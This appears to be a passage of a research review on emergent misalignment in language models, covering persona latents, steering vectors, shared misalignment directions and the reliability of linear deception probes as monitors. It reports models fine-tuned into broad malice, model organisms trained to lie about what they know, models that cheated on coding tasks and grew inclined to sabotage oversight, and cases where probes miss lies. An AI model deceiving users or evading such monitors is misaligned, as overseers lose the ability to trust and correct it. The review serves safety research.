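Other teams have found similar latents in open models. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, found latents for evil characters, manipulation and sarcasm in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested about 30 promising latents in each of four models, and about a fifth caused emergent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on attempts to jailbreak the assistant into an evil mode. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on harmful data made at most 35% misaligned in any of the four models.

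As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered with random latents drawn from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. In the three models for which they report averages, the random latents produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2 to 5% for the latents they had selected by meaning. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments, the best random directions could detect coming misbehaviour quite well, so steering seems to be a more demanding test than detection. But the low average for the selected latents shows that most of them had little effect, and how much a latent increased after fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered.

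### Why bad advice might strengthen a villain

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through characters that the model learned before fine-tuning. To predict web text well, a model needs some representation of the people who speak in it, including cruel and dishonest ones. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens whatever makes that advice more probable. A more active representation of a villain would do this, and it would also make harmful answers more likely on unrelated subjects such as money, women and world government.

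Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation without fine-tuning. They added latent #10 to the original GPT-4o and measured its loss on each training set, which is lower when the model assigns the answers a higher probability. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. This seems to me the best evidence for the persona explanation, because it gives a reason why training would strengthen the latent. It doesn't prove that training strengthens it for that reason, and Wang and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear.

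Results from reinforcement learning also suggest that the villainous character was already available to the model. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is only a score and gave it no villainous text to copy. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona", or "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak.

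Even if such characters come from pretraining, text about villains may not be enough to bring them out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment latents, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text must therefore contribute.

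Other explanations don't depend on the model adopting a character. Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, start from the fact that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Strengthening one feature then partly strengthens its neighbours. They found that features tied to misalignment-inducing data lie closer to harmful features than those tied to harmless data do. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, which is almost the reverse of Wang and colleagues' account. The superposition explanation could well be compatible with the persona explanation, since a villain's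 traits might be neighbours, but the collapse explanation is harder to reconcile with it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was fairly easy. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, and already had prompts that elicited it and a grader that detected it. The fine-tuning was brief, so an autoencoder trained on the base model still worked on the fine-tuned ones. The data were also so narrow that misalignment was likely to be among the biggest internal changes. When they gave up one of these advantages and ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the four strongest latents still came in the top 100. But they would still have needed a test for the misbehaviour to pick out those four by steering. A model that became misaligned over months of varied training would probably be much harder to diagnose.

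### A vector from one example

The methods described so far either average many answers or train an autoencoder on billions of tokens. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, made a steering vector from a single example, adapting a technique developed earlier with Arman Cohan. The model was Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, and the example was a request for a web server, followed by the start of some ordinary code.

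The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the vector that the researcher adds to the activations. One could simply make a piece of harmful code as probable as possible, but that might produce a vector specific to those exact words. Dunefsky instead aimed for a moderate probability:

loss = (log p₁ − c · log p₂)²

Here p₁ is the probability that the steered model continues the harmless request with the harmful code, p₂ is the probability that the unsteered model writes that code when explicitly asked for harmful code, and c is a fixed fraction. Dunefsky made four such vectors, each from a different piece of code, such as a command that deletes every file on the server.

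All four steering vectors made answers to unrelated questions more harmful. When Dunefsky asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, between 2 and 27 of 100 answers contained "surveil", depending on the vector. The unsteered model never used the word. The harmful-code vectors often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added a second vector that suppresses refusal. On its own, this vector changed some answers but caused much less misalignment.

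One example is enough, which is surprising because Betley and colleagues had needed varied training data. A member of the original team suggested in a comment on the post that fine-tuning can memorise a small set of examples, while a single vector has too little capacity for that and so has to encode something more general. Dunefsky largely agreed with this explanation.

But the four vectors differed, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.37. A fifth vector, which Dunefsky trained to make the model answer "Killing all humans" to a question about having fun, had similarities of only 0.08 to 0.11 with the other four. Even these figures are well above chance for vectors with 5,120 entries, so all five are related. Still, two vectors with a similarity of 0.3 share only 9% of their squared length. Many different directions can evidently cause broad misalignment in the same model. None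 of the vectors produced misalignment in every answer, and stronger steering tended to produce talk of hacking instead.

### A direction for misalignment, or for provocation?

Wang and colleagues considered only the latents that increased most after fine-tuning, so they could have missed a latent that changed little but mattered a lot. Two members of the team addressed this in December 2025. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated how much each latent contributed to particular misaligned answers. For a latent with direction d, the estimate at one token of the prompt is:

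attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The vector a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient, which measures how the loss on the answer changes as the activation changes. If moving one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation is 3 units further along d than usual, the attribution is 0.6. This is the estimated rise in loss if the latent returned to its usual level. A latent scores highly only if it both influences the answer and is unusually active. The estimate is approximate because the influence is only roughly constant over those 3 units.

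They applied this method to a misaligned version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. They averaged each latent's attribution over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the average for the aligned answer from the average for the misaligned one. The top 100 latents by attribution included more latents that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by increase in activity, and their average effect was larger.

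The top latent responds to heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model aggressive and extreme. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. Adding it to an aligned model raised misalignment by 53%. They then applied the method to an unrelated problem, a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and the same latent ranked first. Adding it raised this behaviour by 40%.

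So the direction that most strongly caused misalignment in this experiment probably represents something broader than misalignment. Neither steering nor probing can rule out that a direction represents tone. A direction for extreme language can cause malicious answers because malice is one way of being extreme. A monitor based on that direction would presumably also flag harmless text that uses extreme language, such as an angry newspaper column.

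### Why pushing and reversing differ

If fine-tuning only moved a model's activations along one direction, subtracting that movement should undo the misalignment. In *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and subtracting the movement in small models trained from scratch on two artificial languages, which they call worlds. Each prompt is a sequence of abstract steps, and each task has two equally valid answers, such as the first step and the last. They arbitrarily labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", trained the models to give the aligned answers, and then fine-tuned them very briefly on misaligned answers to one task in one domain.

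To find a direction, they ran the aligned and misaligned models on the same inputs, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and took the direction that best fitted the differences. The table gives the share of aligned answers before and after each change. The World 1 results cover all tasks and domains, while the World 2 results cover a single task across ten domains.

| | Fine-tuning on misaligned answers | Adding the direction to the aligned model | Subtracting it from the misaligned model |
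|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 96% → 55% | 96% → 23% | 55% → 64% |
| World 2 | 76% → 38% | 76% → 54% | 38% → 44% |

In World 1, adding the direction did more damage than fine-tuning had, but subtracting it recovered only 9 of the 41 percentage points lost to fine-tuning. In World 2, subtracting it recovered 6 of 38 points. Askin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves the model into a new stable state, which subtracting one direction only partly reverses.

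The result suggests that most of the change lay outside the direction. Fine-tuning altered the weights in every layer, but the researchers computed the direction at only one. Later layers may have come to respond differently to the same activation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the damaging push was five times the natural size of the shift. World 1's pretraining data also contained more "misaligned" answers than "aligned" ones, so the push may partly have restored a tendency learned in pretraining. And these models have no representation of malice, so the experiment is much more informative about how fine-tuning and steering interact than about malicious behavior.

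In larger models the asymmetry can be reversed, with some directions removing misalignment but doing little to cause it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the latents whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The latent with the largest drop is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and seems to represent the helpful assistant. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with under 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the latents that were best at reducing misalignment caused little of it when subtracted from the original GPT-4o. Subtracting the assistant latent mostly made answers more whimsical.

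A direction can therefore remove misalignment without being its cause. OpenAI describes the toxic latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protection against it. Vetter and colleagues also found that the latents best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently repair misaligned models, although another Gemma 2 latent reduced misalignment to about 1%.

Removing several latents at once doesn't always eliminate misalignment either. Arditi and Chen ablated ten misalignment latents in each of two models, which reduced misalignment significantly but not to zero. This is unsurprising given the latents' directions. In Llama, the ten latents had cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.13 with the average shift that fine-tuning produced. If they were at right angles to one another, they would together account for only about 11% of that shift's squared length.

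The most direct test of whether particular directions are necessary is to prevent training from using them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmful data with a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of squared movements towards misalignment)

The sum covers only the 20 latents, and includes a change in a latent's activity only when it goes beyond the original model's level in the misaligned direction. λ sets the weight of the penalty. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful data, while the models still learned to give the bad advice. Penalising random latents did not have this effect.

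When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, the misalignment gradually returned. It returned even when they froze all the layers after the one containing the latents, so its return did not depend on changes in those later layers. The misalignment disappeared again when they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's as the model wrote its answer. The signal was therefore still passing through the same layer, but along directions that the penalty did not cover. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the layer again and found more latents that could steer misalignment, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower for longer.

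Even a set of 20 directions is therefore not strictly necessary for emergent misalignment in this model. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no such penalty, and the first experiment suggests that it mainly uses the blocked directions when they are available. A developer who trained against a known misalignment direction could not assume that the model would keep using it.

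## Do differently trained models share the same misalignment direction?

When researchers fine-tune copies of one model on different kinds of bad advice, the copies usually have similar misalignment directions. Copies fine-tuned on insecure code or profanity often don't, and neither do copies that misbehave on only one subject. This matters for monitoring because deliberately misaligning every new model to find its direction is impractical, and developers would much rather reuse an existing one.

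### Evidence for a shared direction

Soligo and colleagues (2025) originally claimed that differently trained models share a misalignment direction, after fine-tuning copies of one model on several harmful datasets. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, report that the resulting mean-difference directions had cosine similarities above 0.8. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that this held in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two others trained on different data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

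Random vectors are too weak a baseline for comparing fine-tuned copies of one model, because the copies start out alike. Nadaf used a stricter baseline, matched random adapters, to test three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. The three models scored 0.90 on an index of how closely their activation shifts agree, and the random adapters scored 0.11. Training on financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more probable relative to aligned ones. Training on medical advice had the same effect on financial questions, but it was weaker.

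Some of this common structure may exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the original model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in its activations had to come from the description. For each of four domains, including code, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences. The sets from different domains had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

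Nadaf then removed the common directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and removing random directions instead made almost no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent any reckless speaker.

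In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) compared six fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 32B. They computed a misalignment direction for each model from its own harmful and harmless answers to 350 questions. The directions from the financial, sports and medical models had similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another. Those from the legal and security models had a similarity of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the medical model's. A probe trained on any one of the six models beat chance on each of the others. Because the probe was run on finished answers, it may partly have detected harmful wording, which would be much the same in every model.

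### Shared attention heads

If models share a direction, they might also produce it with the same components. Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components in their three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding a vector to the residual stream. This model has 16 heads in each of its 36 layers.

Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model. They measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. They tested all 368 heads in the earlier layers and listed the top five for each of three fine-tuned models. Three heads appeared in all three lists. Three random sets of five heads would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

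They then had each model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads per model, each with the same number of heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
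| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, replacing the top five heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the ten random sets, and it didn't make the answers less coherent. In the medical model, replacing random sets also reduced misalignment somewhat, so only about 11 of the 16 percentage points of reduction are specific to the selected heads. The percentages come from one base model and only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Only three of each model's five heads are shared, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the shared heads.

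To do that, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads between models. They measured a model's preference, meaning the average log-probability per token of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. They then calculated how much of the heads' effect survived the transplant:

fraction = (preference with the donor's heads − preference with the original model's heads) / (the model's own preference − preference with the original model's heads)

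The financial model's preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The transplant from the medical model therefore recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 lost, or 58%. Haseeb and Tahir average the fraction over prompts, which gives 59% in this case and between 83% and 119% for the other five transplants. The heads therefore seem to have similar effects in all three models, at least when the models score fixed text rather than write their own.

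The directions are weaker evidence than the heads. Haseeb and Tahir used the same answer pairs, all from the medical model, for every model. Running the same text through three near-copies of one model would give similar directions even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The ranking of heads is less open to this objection because it depends on what fine-tuning changed.

### Shared changes to the weights

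Different fine-tunes might also change the same part of a model's weights. A low-rank adapter can write to only a few directions, and two fine-tunes overlap if their adapters share some of these directions. Nadaf cites Arturi and colleagues (2025) as finding that narrow fine-tunes on different tasks change overlapping low-rank subspaces of the parameters.

Nadaf also tested whether such a subspace matters. Nadaf built an eight-dimensional one from the weight changes of the three published models, then fine-tuned the original model on harmful data while blocking any change within that subspace. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became worse at playing a bad character on request. This is fairly weak evidence that the shared part of the weights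 drives misalignment.

Two fine-tunes could also start with different weight changes and still converge on a similar activation direction, because later layers evidently transform what an adapter writes. As Nadaf describes Soligo and colleagues' work, the vector that a rank-one adapter wrote had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the mean-difference direction, but the resulting activation differences had a similarity of 0.42 by layer 40.

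### The same content in a different format

The datasets in the experiments above mostly consist of conversational advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the conversational format matters by rewriting training data in another format while keeping the content. One dataset expresses odd tastes, and training on these can also cause emergent misalignment. In the original version, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant mentions out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Changing the format alone cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

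They then compared misalignment directions between copies of the same base model, averaging the cosine similarity over layers:

| Base model | Training data | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
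| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions for liking bad recorder music and giving dangerous medical advice are about as similar as those that Soligo and colleagues found, although the two behaviors have little in common. Rewriting the medical advice as code, which leaves it just as dangerous, lowers the similarity to 0.46, so format seems to matter at least as much as harmfulness. Part of the shared direction may represent a way of talking to users rather than an intention to harm them.

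Li and colleagues also tried to reduce misalignment in the medical version of Olmo by ablating the direction from the insecure-code version. Without any intervention, 4.48% of the medical model's answers were misaligned. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The starting rate is low, and without a random direction for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the increase reflects general damage to the model. Still, the rate should have fallen if the two directions were interchangeable.

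### Misbehaviour learned from harmless data

Bakman and colleagues studied models that learn to misbehave from data with nothing wrong in it. They call this context confusion, because the model carries a behaviour from a context where it is appropriate into one where it isn't. They tested three domains:

- **Gender equality.** The training data concerned farming and animal breeding, where people routinely select by sex. The test questions concerned people, for instance at work.
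- **Privacy.** The training data recommended keeping or sharing material such as research data. The test questions concerned sensitive information such as the user data of a mobile app.
- **Physical safety.** The training data described risky acts that really happen, such as animals jumping from cliffs. The test questions asked about human safety.

They fine-tuned four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on about 1,000 examples per domain. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51% on gender, and from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31% on privacy. It rose less on physical safety, especially in the Llama models, which had already done badly there before fine-tuning. On the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, no model gave more than 2% misaligned answers.

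Bakman and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction for each of the three domains. Adding each direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, but the three directions were nearly at right angles to one another in every layer. The researchers take this as strong evidence against a single "evilness" vector.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that everything a judge marks as misaligned lies along one direction. But a model that recommends keeping users' data isn't necessarily malicious. The privacy direction may represent little more than advice to keep data, and the gender direction little more than advice to choose by sex, in which case we shouldn't expect them to be similar. These models didn't become malicious across many subjects, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that do.

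### Six models compared on LessWrong

An early draft on the forum LessWrong, by the user Megasilverfist, covers models that are more broadly misaligned. It compares six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from three groups of researchers. The steering vectors fell into three pairs:

| Pair | Similarity within the pair |
|---|---|
| Two medical models from different groups | 0.85 |
| Financial and sports models | 0.75 |
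| Models trained on profanity and on malicious answers | 0.41 |

Vectors from different pairs had similarities near zero or below. The medical and profanity vectors, for example, had a similarity of −0.24. Megasilverfist concludes that emergent misalignment has several independent mechanisms rather than a common core.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Each vector came from the layer where it worked best, and the layers varied slightly, which could lower the similarities. Megasilverfist also trained the profanity and malicious models, so differences in training procedure may account for some of the gap between those two models and the others. The draft's introduction also describes a dominant shared component that its results section rejects.

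The steering results are hard to reconcile with full independence, because vectors at right angles can evidently have overlapping effects. By Megasilverfist's measure, the profanity and malicious vectors were 57 to 64% effective on the medical, financial and sports models, while vectors from those models were only 12 to 15% effective on the profanity and malicious models.

### Different patterns of misbehaviour

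Wang and colleagues found that the latents that control misalignment, including the "toxic persona", were so consistent across misaligned models that examining one misaligned version of GPT-4o was enough to find the most relevant ones. But models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice were more likely to give satirical or absurd answers than models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice. According to Megasilverfist's summary of the study, obvious errors activated latents for sarcasm, and subtle errors activated a latent for understatement. Wang and colleagues also trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

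A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ widely in their rates of each kind. Most studies of directions rely on a single misalignment score, which hides these differences.

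Models can share a direction for harmful answers without sharing a whole villainous character. Weckauff and colleagues showed their six models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which was more like them. The financial, sports and medical models chose the misaligned one in 96 to 100% of trials. The insecure-code, legal and security models never did, although the legal and security models gave harmful answers about as readily as those three. Yet the medical model's direction for harmful answers was close to those of the legal and security models. Within each model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly at right angles to the direction for describing itself as misaligned.

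### Do these results conflict?

Most differently trained models don't share the same misalignment direction. The high similarities come mainly from models trained on conversational answers, and the low ones mainly from comparisons involving code, profanity or misbehaviour confined to one subject. There is a plausible reason why similar data should give similar directions. If a layer turns an input h into hW, changing the weights by ΔW shifts the output by hΔW, so similar inputs receive similar shifts, as Bakman and colleagues point out. Real layers aren't linear, but Zhang and colleagues still found that the more the training and test prompts overlapped in activation space, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. Li and colleagues found that prompts closer to the training data in the original model drew worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance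 and "evilness".

At least one disagreement remains, since medical and financial directions were similar in Qwen and Olmo but not in Megasilverfist's Llama models. The base model or the choice of layers could explain the difference. Nadaf's finding that code shares a reckless-speaker subspace with other domains could still be consistent with Li and colleagues' separate direction for insecure code, because Nadaf examined the original model. That model could represent reckless programmers and reckless doctors similarly and still learn insecure code along other directions.

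Comparing different base models is much harder, because their activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) used linear maps between activations to transfer directions among four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, all trained on the same insecure code. Six of the twelve transfers substantially reduced misbehaviour. Qwen's direction, for example, reduced the number of Llama's answers that showed misbehaviour from 79 to 33 out of 115. But in all six cases, a random direction or one at right angles to the mapped direction did comparably well. The transfers therefore don't show that different families share a direction, since almost any sufficiently large change to the activations might disrupt the behaviour.

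The direction found also depends on the extraction method. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns how honestly a model's written reasoning reflects its answer, compares several methods on the same task. The vectors from two versions of the mean-difference method had a similarity of 0.80 in one model, 0.26 in a second and −0.01 in a third. Vectors found by optimisation were nearly at right angles to the mean-difference vectors in all three models, but had comparable effects on behaviour.

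Low similarity is weak evidence that two models misbehave for different reasons. Suppose that two misalignment directions have nothing in common except that each has a similarity of 0.1 with the same latent, which is about as close as Arditi and Chen's latents came to the shift from fine-tuning. The two directions then have a similarity of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with each other, which looks like chance. So models can share the latents that Wang and colleagues found even if their misalignment directions look unrelated.

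The studies also differ in what they call misaligned, and in which activations they subtract:

| Study | What counts as misaligned | Activations compared |
|---|---|---|
| Haseeb and Tahir | Answers that conflict with human values | The same 50 pairs of answers in every model |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Harmful answers, for example ones that endorse stereotypes | Each model's own harmful and harmless answers |
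| Bakman and colleagues | Inappropriate answers in one domain | Each model's own misaligned and aligned answers in that domain |
| Syed | Unrequested code in answers to ordinary questions | The fine-tuned and original models at the end of each prompt |

Syed's direction could include anything that fine-tuning on insecure code changed, whether or not it makes answers worse. Bakman and colleagues' directions include only what separates bad answers from good ones in a single domain, so there is little point in comparing cosine similarities across these studies.

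A better test would keep the base model fixed and vary the subject and format of the training data separately, as Li and colleagues began to do. Researchers would train several copies on each dataset, compute every direction from the same prompts at the same layer, and then ablate each copy's direction from every other copy. Comparing copies trained on the same data would show the most agreement to expect, and ablating random directions would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the model in general. If there is one common direction, ablating the direction found with financial code should reduce misalignment in a model trained on medical advice about as much as ablating that model's own direction. If ablation works only between models trained on the same format, a monitor built from one kind of bad data could easily miss misalignment caused by another.

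## Can one linear probe recognise deception in general?

No linear probe has yet been shown to recognise deception in general. A probe trained on one kind of deception often does poorly on another, and in one test a probe scored most honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Larger probes with far more training data did much better in 2026, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most lies or raise mostly false alarms.

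A general probe would be most useful for detecting deception, because a good lie looks just like an honest answer, whereas a second model can usually recognise malicious advice by reading it.

### Training and testing a probe

Most recent deception probes follow a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, apply it to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google:

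1. Take a simple statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Present it as the model's own answer twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Drop the last five tokens, so that the text stops before it becomes true or false ("The blue whale is the").
4. Record the activations of the remaining tokens at one layer, and train a logistic regression to tell which prompt came first.

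The words of the answer are the same in both cases, so the probe has to use whatever the prompt changed inside the model. That may be an intention to deceive or only a trace of the instruction, which was the problem with Zou and colleagues' honesty direction. The only way to tell which is to test the probe on answers the model wrote itself, in situations where it had reasons to lie other than an instruction.

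In early tests, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe worked on a model that concealed insider trading and on one that deliberately underperformed in safety evaluations. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. When the UK AI Security Institute replicated the work for *Did you lie*, it found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

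### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The choice of prompt explained 70.6%, or 71.0% on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. In the first experiment, no other choice explained more than 3%. They conclude that these probes detect intent rather than subject matter. The result fits that conclusion, but the percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and they tried only three layers.

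They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and forgery, along with many general ones, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Prompts used to train the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The default pair | 0.689 |
| The best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

A better general probe therefore gained 0.032, while matching the probe to the dataset gained 0.108. The second figure is too high because the researchers tried every probe on the test data and kept the best one. When they chose the best probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new test data for each kind of deception. The probe trained for that kind ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three by chance.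 Knowing what kind of deception to expect helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe, and developers often won't know what to expect.

The average also combines very different scores across datasets. When the prompt told the model to convince the user of something false, the default probe scored 0.984, leaving almost no room for improvement. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they have been shown to know, it scored only 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The best probe there, trained on prompts about lying under pressure, scored 0.697.

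In one MASK example, the default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. A probe trained on prompts about overt lies did not flag the model's answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to a departure from the role, which in this case called for a lie.

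A probe trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Such a probe can exploit any quirk of its dataset, so the figure is an upper limit. Still, some direction separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly in nearly every dataset, and the direction differed between datasets. There are probably fewer than 16 separate directions, because the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85.

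### When honest answers score higher than lies

Liars' Bench, a collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried several kinds of probe on four of its test sets, using Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Their training data included 1,000 examples from a separate dataset of lies. An ordinary linear probe, about two-thirds of the way through the model, gave these results:

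| Test set | What the model lies about | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Itself, for example whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.56 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject | 0.31 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 |

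An AUROC of 0.13 means that the honest answer got a higher deception score than the deceptive one in 87% of pairs. Reversing the probe would raise the AUROC to 0.87, but knowing to do that requires labelled examples of this particular lie. Moustafa and colleagues cite a similar score of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B in the original benchmark, so the result isn't limited to one model.

The reversal may occur because the probe partly detects bad behaviour in general. In the last test set, the model lies by denying that it has dangerous knowledge, which is close to what a well-behaved assistant does when it refuses a request. When it answers honestly, it admits that it knows how to do something terrible. A probe that partly detects bad behaviour would therefore score the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because *Did you lie* found mislabelled answers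 in the harm-pressure tests.

More complicated probes hardly helped. The best of them, which separates truth from whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, averaged 0.48 across the four sets and two layers, compared with 0.47 for the linear probe. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best option for any test set. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that developers should look at combining specialised probes.

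### Lies that come from training

*Did you lie* points out that a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may not be lying, because it might have come to believe the claim or learned the sentence as a reflex. The researchers therefore built 13 model organisms whose written reasoning shows that they know what they are hiding. One assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French. When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender but should deny this, and then does.

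Before testing these models, the researchers tested detectors on 31 open models that they had simply prompted to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models, but this result didn't carry over to the model organisms. The table gives median results for two kinds of probe. The follow-up probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply when it is asked whether it lied. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

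| Probe | Measure | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Standard | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Follow-up | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both probes still ranked trained lies above honest answers three times out of four. But the researchers had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and the standard probe was nearly useless at that threshold.

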